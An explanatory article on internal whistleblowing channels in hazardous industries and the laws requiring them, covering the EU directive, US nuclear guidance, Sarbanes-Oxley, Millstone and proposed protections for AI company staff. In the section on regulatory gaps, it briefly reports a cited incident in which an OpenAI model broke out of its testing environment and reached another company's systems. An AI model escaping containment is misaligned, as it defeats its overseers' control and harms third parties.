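# Internal whistleblowing systems in hazardous industries, and the laws that require them

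## What is an internal whistleblowing system?

An internal whistleblowing system is how a firm takes reports of danger or wrongdoing from its own staff outside the normal line of command. It includes an internal channel, such as a hotline, a web form or a named officer, that workers can use instead of going to a manager. It also includes rules for investigating reports, informing the board, answering the people who made them and protecting those people from punishment. Some firms run such systems by choice, while others have a channel duty, which is a legal obligation to set up and run an internal channel. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which covers breaches of EU law in fields from nuclear safety to consumer protection, requires member states to impose that duty on private employers with 50 or more workers. Companies that train the most powerful AI models are the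 newest group to have a channel duty.

An invented case shows why a firm might need a second route for reporting problems. Before a chemical plant restarts after a maintenance shutdown, somebody has to pressure-test a vessel that holds a toxic liquid. This means filling the vessel with water, pumping the pressure above the working level, and checking whether it holds. An engineer going through the paperwork finds a test certificate with a date, a reading and the signature of the engineer's own boss. But nobody ran the test, because the only test pump on the site was away for repair that whole week.

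The obvious way to raise a safety problem is to tell your supervisor, and it is also the most common. In survey figures that the Ethics and Compliance Initiative published in 2021, 44% of reports of misconduct went to a supervisor and 25% to an ethics or compliance department, and some people told both, according to the Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022). In the invented plant, though, the supervisor is the manager who signed the false document. The manager might order a late test, which would at least make the vessel safe. But the manager might instead produce a second false document or tell the engineer to drop the matter, and nobody higher up would find out, because news about the vessel reaches them through the manager. The plant's routine defect log is no better if the manager closes the entries. The engineer could go over the manager's head,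 but the next boss up may be the person who wanted the plant running by Monday.

The manager also writes the engineer's performance review. The main problem is that one person controls both what the firm learns and the career of anyone who would report a concern. Similar problems have occurred at real plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) links severe safety problems at two US nuclear plants, Millstone in Connecticut and Davis-Besse in Ohio, to workplaces that ignored workers or retaliated against them.

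### What a separate channel adds

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), written for US nuclear firms and their contractors, recommends an "alternative process" for employees who don't want to raise a concern with their managers or through the corrective action program, the plant's routine system for logging and fixing problems. Under the guidance, the office running this process should accept walk-ins, hotline calls and notes left in a drop box. It should be easy to find, but workers should be able to visit it discreetly. Concerns raised there should get the same technical review as those in the routine system and be prioritized by their importance to safety. Senior managers should receive regular analyses of the concerns.

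Such an office gives the engineer someone to tell who does not answer to the manager, and a record that the manager cannot close. Someone else can then compare the pump's repair slip with the certificate without revealing who noticed the problem. The final draft of *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes open reports from confidential ones, where the recipient knows the reporter's name but withholds it, and anonymous ones, where the reporter never gives it. Neither confidentiality nor anonymity is perfect, because if only two people handle test certificates, the manager will guess who reported. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends a separate process only for organisations large enough to support one. In a firm of a dozen people, the named officer may well work closely with the accused. Under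 the ISO guideline, the firm receives, assesses and addresses each report, then concludes the case.

### Inside, outside and in public

The engineer does not have to use the internal channel. An external report goes to a body outside the firm, such as a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. A public disclosure makes the information public, for instance through a newspaper. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, a research review, describes a typical path in which people start with an organisation's formal channel, then go to supervisory authorities and sometimes the media as they come to think that ordinary governance has failed.

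The engineer's choice of route can determine whether the law protects them. If the false certificate counts as a breach under the European Union's directive, the engineer may go straight to the designated authority. Member states must encourage people to report internally first, but only where the firm can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation.

The directive sets stricter conditions for going public. As a rule, it protects a public disclosure if the person has already reported to the authority, with or without an internal report first, and got no appropriate action in time. Feedback on an internal report can take up to three months from acknowledgement, which is too long if an unsafe plant is due to restart within days. The directive also protects people who go public without waiting for a response, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there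 is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an external report would bring retaliation or stand little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

Definitions also differ on what people may report. A false test certificate is wrongdoing under any of them. Suppose instead that the manager ran an honest test to the legal minimum, but the engineer thinks the vessel is too corroded for the minimum to be enough. Nobody has broken a law. ISO would still count this, since it defines wrongdoing as acts or omissions that can cause harm and includes risks to public safety. The campaign group Transparency International probably would too, since its definition of whistleblowing, as quoted in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, includes "hazardous activities" alongside corrupt and illegal ones. The EU directive is narrower. It covers unlawful acts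 in its listed fields and acts that defeat the purpose of the rules there, so the engineer would have to argue that the minimum test defeated the rules' purpose. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis from the legal research group LawAI, finds a similar gap in California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of violations but not reports of serious public dangers that involve no violation. This is a problem for new technologies, which may well create dangers before there are rules to cover them.

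### Retaliation

Retaliation is any harm done to a worker because of a report. Dismissal is the clearest form, but the EU directive lists many others, including withheld training, a bad reference, ostracism, an industry blacklist and a psychiatric referral. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance uses a narrower term, "adverse action", for a step by the employer that worsens someone's pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. If colleagues stop eating lunch with an engineer because of a report, that is ostracism under the directive, but it fits the American definition much less easily. ISO has the broadest definition, which also includes a firm's failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm to the reporter.

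What all of these have in common is the word "because", and it is where most of the difficulty lies. Engineers who report their bosses sometimes also miss deadlines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that senior managers check a proposed dismissal or demotion before it happens, by asking four things:

- Did the worker do something the law protects, such as raising a safety concern?
- Is the employer proposing an adverse action?
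- Did the employer know about the protected act?
- Is there evidence that the one led to the other?

Under the commission's rules, an action is retaliatory if the report was even part of the reason for it. Warning signs in the guidance include a supervisor acting in an unexplained hurry and a penalty out of line with the worker's earlier reviews. If the engineer had five years of good appraisals and then a terrible one a month after calling the hotline, someone should ask whether the call was part of the reason.

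### How whistleblowing differs from near-miss reporting

Firms in hazardous industries also collect more routine reports, of near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. OSHA's *Incident Investigation*, a guidance page from the US workplace safety agency, calls it a close call and urges employers to investigate it as they would an injury. Suppose the same engineer had found a valve half open a month earlier and shut it before anything leaked. The engineer's report would go into the plant's safety management system, its documented routine for finding hazards, judging risks, acting on them and checking the result. Someone would ask whether the valve needed a better label, and the manager might even be grateful for the report. If anyone was at fault, it might be the engineer, who was perhaps the last person to touch the valve.

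In aviation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic staff and others to report certain safety events within 72 hours, and requires their employers to run a voluntary reporting system as well. Its sole stated aim is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Employers therefore may not penalise the reporter or anyone named in the report based on the information the reporter supplied. The whistleblower directive also gives accused people rights, such as the presumption of innocence and a chance to be heard, but they may still face a penalty.

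The no-blame promise does not cover the false certificate. The aviation regulation withdraws its protection in cases of wilful misconduct, and signing for a test that never happened is hard to describe as anything else. Other safety schemes have similar limits. CIRAS's *What is confidentiality and why is it important*, a page from a British confidential reporting service for transport workers, distinguishes the service from whistleblowing because whistleblowing "presumes wrongdoing". ATSB's *REPCON*, the rail reporting scheme of Australia's transport safety investigator, excludes criminal conduct and serious, imminent threats to life, and does not guarantee confidentiality for reports of either. A worker who reports a crime to a scheme like that, thinking it is a whistleblower line, could lose the confidentiality they expected.

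People can be afraid to report near misses too. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, cite nine barriers to incident reporting that a researcher named Bridges listed in 2000, starting with fear of discipline, fear of teasing and fear of an investigation. CIRAS found that a fifth of the people who came to it in 2021/22 without first trying their employer's own channels had avoided those channels for fear of retribution. (These people had already chosen an outside service, so the share among all workers could be quite different.) Whistleblowers have more to fear, mostly because their reports often accuse someone with the power to hurt them, which near-miss reports usually don't.

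One channel may still carry both kinds of report, because the engineer often cannot tell at first which kind this is. Perhaps a contractor brought a second pump and the certificate is honest. A worker who must choose between a "hazard" form and a "misconduct" form before knowing which applies may fill in neither. The alternative process that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends takes any concern that a worker would rather not raise elsewhere, and under ISO's guideline the firm sorts reports after they arrive. But the firm cannot extend to everyone the no-blame rule that encourages people to report honest mistakes. If it applied that rule to the false certificate, it would be protecting the manager.

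AI policy has also begun to separate whistleblowing from incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats whistleblower protection as a way to find out what AI companies know, and covers the reporting of harmful events after a model's release in a separate section.

### Three legal tools

Whistleblower laws can forbid retaliation, provide rewards for reporting, or require firms to run a reporting channel. A legislature can adopt any of these measures without the others.

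An anti-retaliation law gives workers a remedy for retaliation, whether or not the firm has an internal channel. According to LawAI, the worker can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get the old job back. No single US federal statute protects private-sector workers in general from retaliation. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railroad employees, and states have added their own laws. California's general statute covers reports made inside the company as well as to the government, so an engineer there could be protected for an internal report even if the firm has no hotline.

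Rewards are rarer, though LawAI notes that a few US statutes offer substantial sums to people who bring the government valuable information. These rewards are for external reports, so if anything they give the engineer a reason to skip the internal channel. The EU directive has no reward scheme.

A firm's duty to set up a reporting channel applies before anything has gone wrong. Under the directive, the firm must have a secure way to receive reports and must designate an impartial person or department to follow them up. The directive also forbids retaliation, which is a separate obligation. Under the American nuclear rules of 2005, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations prohibited retaliation, but its guidance on an alternative reporting process was only advice.

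If the law only bans retaliation, the engineer can sue after being fired but may still have nobody inside the firm to tell except the manager and people close to the manager. A law that only requires a reporting channel gives the engineer someone to tell, but no recourse if the manager retaliates with a poor performance review. Fear of retaliation often keeps people quiet, as the European Union acknowledges in the directive's preamble, so a channel without protection may get few reports.

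In an inspection, government officials or people acting for them check a firm's sites, records or products, and they can do this without anyone inside the firm speaking up. Inspectors can also examine the internal whistleblowing system itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 2005 advice partly on inspections of firms whose programs had run into trouble. But an inspector who asks for the pressure-test records at the invented plant will find a certificate with a date, a reading and a signature, all in order. To catch the lie, the inspector would have to ask where the pump was that week, and would not know to ask that without hearing from the engineer.

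## Why do regulators require firms to listen to their own staff?

At the invented chemical plant, the engineer knows that the pressure test never happened, but the inspector doesn't. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows something that another party needs and cannot easily find out. Most of the argument for requiring firms to have internal reporting channels starts from this asymmetry.

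Like inspectors, a company's directors, its auditors and the government are short of information. They all watch the company from outside and depend heavily on what its executives tell them, as the law professor Richard Moberly argues in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Structural Model to Encourage Corporate Whistleblowers* (2006). Junior staff often know more. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, so many employees knew about the manipulated earnings that they joked about them at company parties. Moberly also cites a survey in which whistleblowers reported about a third of the frauds and other economic crimes against businesses. The share could be quite different for physical hazards, because people can notice some of them, such as leaks, without a whistleblower.

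Technology can also change faster than officials and courts can decide the rules. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. At first nobody was sure whether it was legal. By the time the courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology. Lower courts found those sites legal, but the Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 2005.

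In the meantime, a danger may break no law, like the corroded vessel that passed its minimum test. Bullock and Arnold imagine an AI company whose safety test shows that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, then publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this would be illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its cybersecurity testing environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

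Firms can also act on a report faster than regulators can. A plant manager's superiors can stop a restart the same evening, while a regulator has to open a case. Moberly gives examples from finance. An anonymous letter about false accounts at Symbol Technologies reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in April 2001, and the indictments came three years later. At the telecoms company WorldCom, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, took evidence of fraud directly to the board in 2002, and the board fired the chief financial officer and admitted the fraud publicly. WorldCom still went bankrupt, so even a quick response may not help if the internal report comes too late.

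### Why firms do too little on their own

These reports are useful enough that some firms seek them out even when no law requires it, occasionally because their owners insist. In 2005 a group of Wal-Mart's institutional shareholders asked the company to review its controls, partly because it had fired an employee who alleged accounting abuse by a senior executive. Most companies never get that much attention from shareholders or the press.

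The deeper problem is that a firm may bear only part of the loss from an accident. Suppose that waiting for the test pump would cost the invented plant $2 million in lost production. Without the test, there is a 1% chance that the vessel fails and does $500 million of damage. The firm would bear $100 million of that, and its workers and neighbours would bear the rest. The firm's expected loss from skipping the test is then $1 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. The expected loss to everyone together is $5 million, which is more than the cost of waiting. A firm that considers only its own losses has little reason to pay for a hotline that will bring it more reports of risks like this one.

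Lawsuits are supposed to make firms pay for the harm they do to others, but Coglianese and Lazer (2003) note in *Management-Based Regulation* that the threat of liability is sometimes inadequate. They add that a firm may overlook even safety improvements that would save it money, because it doesn't expect the savings to justify the cost of looking for them.

Managers have their own reasons to avoid bad news. Moberly quotes another legal scholar, Richard Painter, who observes that exposure can end a manager's career while only temporarily damaging the company's reputation. Managers may therefore overestimate how much a working channel would harm the firm, and they often decide whether to build one. Directors may also prefer not to know about wrongdoing, because it is very hard to prove that a US director failed in the duty of care without showing that the director knew about it.

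A legal requirement can also make a reporting channel less awkward to introduce. A company that sets up a hotline on its own initiative may seem to distrust its supervisors, but they don't need to take it personally if every company has to have one.

Moberly thinks firms will accept channels for reporting financial fraud more readily than channels for reporting safety problems. Fraud usually hurts a company's own shareholders, whereas illegally dumping toxic waste may save them money. The case for a legal duty is therefore stronger in hazardous industries than in finance, but firms in hazardous industries are also more likely to comply grudgingly.

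### Telling firms to manage their own risks

The duty to run an internal reporting channel is a form of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. They sort regulation by the stage at which government steps in. A technology-based rule specifies the equipment or method a firm must use, such as a particular relief valve on every pressure vessel. A performance-based rule sets a required result, such as a limit on how much gas the plant may release. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to work out what could go wrong at its own site, write procedures to prevent it and check that they work.

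Each of the older approaches depends on conditions that hazardous industries often lack. Technology-based rules work best when firms are similar and their methods change little for years. Performance-based rules need a result that officials can measure cheaply. Major accidents are too rare to be a good measure, so a plant that has gone ten years without one may be safe or just lucky. Coglianese and Lazer think the theoretical case for management-based rules is strongest where firms vary and results are hard to measure.

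Meat inspection shows how regulators arrive at this approach. US inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method called "poke and sniff" that is not much use against bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to identify the points in their own production where they could control contamination, set limits for each point, monitor those points and keep records. The department can inspect the plans and records but doesn't have to approve a plan in advance. US regulators developed similar planning rules for hazardous chemicals after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people.

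In 1982 Braithwaite called much the same idea enforced self-regulation, and he and Ayres discussed it at greater length in 1992. The firm writes its own rules, and the state makes sure it does so. Coglianese and Lazer credit Ayres and Braithwaite with two of the main arguments for this approach: the people who know most about the risks make the decisions, and firms may comply better with rules they wrote themselves and therefore find reasonable. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do so adequately.

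Whistleblowing is not one of Coglianese and Lazer's case studies, but a duty to set up a reporting channel fits their definition of management-based regulation well. The regulator requires the firm to have a way of hearing about dangers, without listing which ones staff should report or what repairs should follow. The duty may also help with a weakness of the whole approach, which is that a firm can write an excellent plan and ignore it. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals allows this, since it requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out. Staff can see whether anyone follows the plan, which an official may be unable to tell from reading it.

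Management-based rules are not a replacement for other kinds of rules. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) conclude that the results of such strategies are too small and unreliable for them to become the main way of protecting the environment.

### Enron and section 301

Before 2002, US law encouraged private companies to set up reporting channels but did not generally require them. Under sentencing guidelines from 1991, a court could cut a convicted company's fine by up to 95% if the company already had an effective programme for preventing and detecting crime, including a way for staff to report crimes. According to Moberly, only three organisations earned a reduction between 1992 and 2005. The guidelines did not specify who should receive the reports, so companies tended to send them up through management.

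In August 2001 an Enron accountant, Sherron Watkins, warned the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, in a letter that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Enron appeared to meet the standard when Lay asked a law firm, Vinson & Elkins, to investigate, but the firm had approved many of the transactions that worried Watkins. One of its lawyers assured the board's audit committee that it need not look further, and no director asked to see Watkins's letter. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

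*Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly, 2012), a review written ten years after the Act passed, reports that Watkins's supervisor tried to fire her and that Enron asked its outside lawyers whether it could. The lawyers advised that neither Texas nor federal law protected her. Senators were outraged when this advice became public, and the Senate's report on the bill that became the Act blamed a "corporate code of silence" for letting wrongdoing continue.

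In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned retaliation and, in section 301, required listed companies to set up a channel for complaints. The duty falls on the board's audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the company's accounts. The committee must set up procedures for receiving complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, and employees must be able to raise concerns anonymously. A company that does not comply can lose its stock exchange listing. The SEC let each company design its own procedures, reasoning that a small firm and a multinational would need different ones. Section 301 covers only accounting and auditing, so it would not cover a report about an untested pressure vessel.

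In a 2006 article, Moberly calls a required channel of this kind the "structural model" and contrasts it with laws that only forbid retaliation. Those laws rarely specify whom a worker should tell, so a worker may be protected for making a report that never gets past a supervisor. Section 301 requires a channel to people who are independent of management.

Where a report goes matters because managers can block or filter it, in Moberly's terms. Managers block a report when they stop it from reaching anyone who could act. In August 2001 a finance vice president at Global Crossing, another telecoms company, wrote to its chief ethics officer about improper accounting, and top executives never passed the letter to the board or the auditors. Filtering is subtler, as when Enron's directors eventually learned of Watkins's allegations, but with a law firm's assurance that nothing was wrong.

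Moberly expects independent directors to behave differently, since a scandal would damage their reputations and they have almost nothing to gain financially from breaking the law. A documented complaint also makes it much harder for them to claim later that they didn't know. A direct route to the directors might also persuade more people to speak up. Across six surveys that Moberly cites, an average of 42% of employees who saw wrongdoing reported it. Research suggests that people are deterred even more by believing nothing will change than by fearing retaliation.

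In 2006 this was a prediction, based largely on research into earlier whistleblowing. The 2012 review is more pessimistic. Employees in the US mortgage industry tried to warn of trouble before the 2008 financial crisis, but company officers, regulators and law enforcement agencies ignored them. A direct route to the right person doesn't ensure that the person will act on a warning. At the Office of Special Counsel, the US government's channel for federal employees, the response to complaints had already depended heavily on who was in charge. The first two special counsels ordered investigations in about 25% of complaints, but from 1983 a new one ordered them in about 7.5%.

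### Cosmetic compliance and other objections

A company could comply with section 301 on paper by advertising a phone number and ignoring the calls. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) suggests that internal compliance structures in general may be largely for show. In fields from environmental to employment discrimination law, US law reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that its structures are "effective". Krawiec finds little evidence that such structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't. Part of the problem is that the law is vague, so businesses and their compliance professionals, who have the most at stake, get to shape what it means while officials are putting it into practice.

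Moberly accepts much of this, having seen how little Enron's programme achieved. One remedy in the 2006 article is to have companies publish how their channel works, how many complaints it received, what they were about and how they ended. Companies might also have to publish whether the people who complained still work there. If a company with 50,000 employees reported no complaints in a year, investors and regulators would have a reason to ask why. Moberly concedes that publication could tempt managers to suppress complaints to improve the figures.

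The other remedy is a safe harbour. A regulator or an independent auditor would examine a channel in advance, and a company that passed would have some protection in later court cases. This is a weaker answer to Krawiec, because having a compliance system would still reduce a company's liability. A careful examination would help, but the examiner would have to distinguish a real system from a good imitation, which outsiders find difficult. A plain duty that doesn't reduce liability at least gives firms less to gain by pretending. It doesn't guarantee a working channel, so the case for the duty still depends on evidence that firms find and fix dangers through these channels.

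Critics also fear that internal channels let a firm hear about a danger first and hide it from regulators. Moberly himself lists avoiding bad publicity and government intervention among the benefits of internal reporting for companies, which is close to the critics' complaint. The reply is that section 301 sends reports to directors who can face sanctions if they fail to investigate and disclose serious misconduct. It also leaves employees free to go to the authorities, and the record of an internal complaint can later help investigators prove what the company knew. This reply seems convincing only if employees can still go to the authorities in practice. If workers believe that the law protects only internal reports, the channel could keep problems from the regulator.

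Reports that turn out to be wrong also do harm. Complaints tend to rise after a company opens a channel, and many will concern ordinary workplace grievances. Directors could spend their time on those and miss the serious ones. Some people may lie in their reports, perhaps to hurt a rival or to make themselves harder to fire. Managers might also become too cautious and avoid lawful decisions that could get them reported.

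Moberly cites research suggesting that malicious reports are rare, and argues that honest mistakes are easier to deal with inside the firm. If an engineer is wrong about a pressure test, someone can produce the missing paperwork before the story reaches a newspaper. To reduce the directors' workload, Moberly would let an ombudsman or an outside company sort the complaints, provided that it answers to the audit committee and not to executives. The committee might then see only complaints serious enough that, if true, the company would have to disclose them to investors. That threshold makes sense for accounting complaints but would be risky for a chemical plant, where the early sign of a disaster may be a small leak that no investor would care about.

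### The argument for AI developers

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academics and policy experts for advice on governing AI. The resulting report, published by Bommasani and colleagues in June 2025, took no position on any bill. The reasons it gives are therefore advice to lawmakers, not an explanation of how they voted.

For AI, the main reason is the same information gap, in an industry that discloses little. A 2024 index scored 14 major AI developers on how much they make public. They averaged 47% for disclosing the risks of their models and 31% for disclosing what they do to reduce those risks. Most of what outsiders know about the companies' practices comes from the companies' own disclosures, whether voluntary or required by a standard or law. Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify", in which whistleblowers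 help to supply what those disclosures leave out.

They also point out that an AI company could violate its own safety policy when releasing a model, create a clear risk, and still break no existing law. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" risk reporting from cybersecurity. US protections are generally stronger for government employees than for private-sector employees, but private companies build most of the leading models.

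Protecting contractors as well as employees might bring more problems to light, but companies might need extra reporting channels. Workers also need to know whether to report to the company's board or to a designated government body. A clear, secure route makes reporting easier and helps protect trade secrets and technical details that someone could misuse.

Bommasani and colleagues deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, though they call both essential. Bullock and Arnold recount how news broke in May 2024 that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure agreements or lose the shares they had earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus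 on illegal activity.

Bullock and Arnold argue that a ban on retaliation places very little burden on AI companies, which only have to refrain from punishing people. A duty to provide a reporting channel is more demanding, because someone has to receive and investigate the reports. California has since passed SB 53, which covers reports of catastrophic risk.

In finance, whistleblowing laws have usually followed a disaster. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron collapsed and added further protections after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues argue that Congress should not wait for a catastrophe in AI, because it already has ample evidence of how AI companies can keep their staff quiet.

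## What makes an internal channel credible?

A law that requires a firm to open an internal channel cannot make anyone use it. Workers will use it if they think that someone will act on their reports and that they won't suffer for reporting. Whether they are right depends on a series of fairly routine steps after the report arrives, and a failure at any one of them can undo the rest.

### One report, step by step

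Suppose the engineer at the hypothetical chemical plant calls the hotline on a Thursday to report the certificate for a pressure test that nobody ran, and the plant restarts on Monday.

The person who takes the call should write down facts that someone else can check, such as which vessel is involved, the date on the certificate, where the pump was that week, and who else knows. The call should produce a numbered, dated record that the manager cannot open or edit. The process can fail if nobody listens to the voicemail until Tuesday, or if the call taker writes "concern about paperwork" and leaves out the pump, so the investigator has nothing to check. Boeing's *Global Sustainability Report* (2026) counts 4,624 requests to the company's ethics office for an investigation in the year to October 2025, of which 1,300 did not contain enough information to investigate.

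The engineer also has to decide whether to give their name. If they do, the investigator can call back with questions. If they don't, the office can issue a case number and a password so that the engineer can log in and answer questions anonymously. In a small team, the manager may still guess who called, perhaps by remembering who asked about the certificate on Wednesday. The investigator can request every test certificate from the shutdown, so that the request doesn't reveal which vessel the report is about.

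Confidentiality can also fail because someone passes the report on. Romero (2026), in *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR*, describes a lawsuit alleging that the human resources department forwarded a confidential complaint to the manager it accused. These are one side's allegations, but employees who read about them may hesitate to give their names when reporting.

Next, someone has to decide how urgent the report is. The engineer's call raises two questions, whether the vessel is safe and whether the manager lied, and they need different timetables. The safety question needs an answer before Monday, so it should go on the day of the call to someone who can hold the restart. That person can order a test without knowing who called or deciding who is to blame. The question about the manager can take weeks. A firm that treats the whole report as a misconduct case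 may put it in a queue behind less urgent cases and fill the vessel with toxic liquid before anyone reads it.

The investigator starts with the case record and the authority to demand documents, and should finish with a finding and the evidence for it. The investigator's pay and promotion should not depend on the manager or on anyone who wanted the plant running on schedule. Outsiders aren't always independent. Enron, for example, hired a law firm that had approved many of the deals in question. The investigator also needs technical knowledge, because even an independent lawyer may be unable to tell a real test record from a copied one.

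A finding still has to lead to a decision. Someone must order any repairs, decide what happens to the manager and record whether the report was true, false or impossible to settle. This step fails if the person who receives the finding has no power over the production schedule, or has a bonus that depends on that schedule. A firm may also act on only part of the finding, by testing the vessel but leaving the same manager in charge of the next certificate.

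The engineer should then hear what the investigator found and what the firm did. The firm may have to keep the manager's punishment private, but it can tell the engineer that a test took place on Saturday and that the vessel passed. The engineer may also notice a mistake in what the firm reports, such as the investigator having checked the wrong vessel. An engineer who hears nothing will probably assume that nothing happened, and may tell colleagues so.

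The board needs less detail. It should see every case that could have killed someone, and totals for the rest, including how many are still open and how long they have been open. Directors can then ask questions and provide money or staff where the answers are poor. If the executives write the summary, though, they may report the false certificate only as one of 14 closed "documentation issues".

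The last step comes months later, after the engineer's next performance review. Someone outside the manager's control compares the engineer's rating, pay, shifts and assignments with what they were before the call, and with those of similar colleagues. If any of these have got worse for no good reason, the firm opens a new case. A check that looks only for dismissals will miss a poor review or a transfer to nights. The firm can't run this check for workers who report anonymously, so they give up some protection.

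### The reporter's decision

The engineer has to guess in advance how well all of this will go. A simple inequality describes the choice. The engineer reports if

p × V > q × C

where p is the chance that the report changes something, V is what that change is worth to the engineer, q is the chance of retaliation, and C is what retaliation would cost the engineer.

V is usually much smaller than the potential harm. A burst vessel might do $500 million of damage, but mostly to other people, so V depends largely on how much the engineer cares about them. Suppose the engineer would give up $200,000 to get the vessel tested, which makes V $200,000, and that C is $100,000, for lost pay and a long job search. These figures and the probabilities below are invented.

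| Channel | p | q | p × V | q × C | Does the engineer report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hotline | 10% | 30% | $20,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Hotline run by the manager's own department | 10% | 30% | $20,000 | $30,000 | No |
| Hotline with an independent investigator | 40% | 30% | $80,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Hotline that protects names but has no independent investigator | 10% | 10% | $20,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

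The hotline run by the manager's department is a paper channel. The firm can show a regulator the phone line and posters it paid for, but they have changed neither p nor q, so the engineer stays quiet. With these values, the engineer reports whenever p is more than half of q, so a firm can get the report by raising p or lowering q far enough. If futility deters people more than fear does, as the research Moberly cites suggests, a firm that promises protection but does nothing to improve its investigations may be addressing the less important problem.

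The inequality also shows why a channel should accept both named and anonymous reports. Suppose the firm has the independent investigator, and withholding a name cuts the chance of retaliation from 30% to 5% but also cuts the chance of a result from 40% to 15%, because the investigator has less information. The engineer expects to gain $50,000 by reporting openly ($80,000 minus $30,000) and $25,000 by reporting anonymously ($30,000 minus $5,000), so the engineer gives a name. Suppose also that retaliation would cost a colleague $300,000, because the colleague's visa depends on the job. The colleague expects to lose $10,000 by giving a name and to gain $15,000 by withholding it, so would report only if the firm accepts anonymous reports.

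The worker's estimates of these chances may be far from the truth. A firm could hire an excellent investigator and still get no calls, because nobody on the night shift has heard of a case that ended well. One colleague who lost a job after reporting can raise coworkers' estimates of q for years. The inequality also leaves out duty and outside channels. Some people report because they think it is their duty, whatever the odds, and an engineer who expects little from the hotline may call the regulator instead.

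### Millstone

An outsider can't observe p or q, and a firm's policies reveal little about them. Millstone, a three-reactor nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, had a programme for handling safety concerns and many studies of its performance. According to the *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addressed to the plant's owner, the company's own reviews since 1991 had repeatedly found that managers lacked accountability, failed to resolve problems properly, and tended to punish people who raised concerns instead of rewarding them.

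In January 1996 a company team looked again and found many of the same problems, because the company had not carried out the earlier recommendations in a coordinated and effective way. It also found that managers were generally unable to admit mistakes and that executives had never given the concerns programme enough support.

Meanwhile, workers were taking their concerns outside the company. In December 1995, the NRC had begun reviewing ten years of concerns at Millstone and how both the company and the commission had handled them. The review found that the commission was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, and concluded that the company's own programmes weren't working. Workers also believed that the company had not properly disciplined managers who discriminated against people for speaking up. They had good reason to think that p was low and q was high.

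In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to fix this before restarting any of the three reactors. The company had 60 days to produce and start carrying out a plan for resolving employees' concerns and protecting those who raised them. It also had to hire an outside organisation, subject to the NRC's approval, to oversee the work. The overseers had to have no previous direct involvement in the activities they were overseeing, and the company had to let them move freely around the site.

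The overseers had to check the technical reviews of concerns, audit investigations into harassment complaints, examine how workers learned about results, and survey staff on whether these processes were working. A worker could also bring a concern to the overseers, who would first encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker refused both, the overseers had to forward the concern to the NRC. They would limit who learned the worker's name, but they could not keep it from the NRC.

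The order was also hard to satisfy with paperwork. The overseers had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least every quarter, so the company could not soften their findings first. Oversight had no end date and would continue until the company showed "by its performance" that it had corrected the conditions behind the order. The company also had a strong reason to satisfy the commission, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

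In a 1998 paper, NRC staff named three issues for the restart of Millstone Unit 3, one of which was the company's progress on its concerns programme and on making people feel free to speak up. Marty Bowling, an executive from another power company who led the recovery of Unit 2, blamed ineffective leadership for Millstone's problems. But he explained in Nuclear Engineering International that replacing the leaders was not enough, because the company also had to rebuild the processes those leaders had broken.

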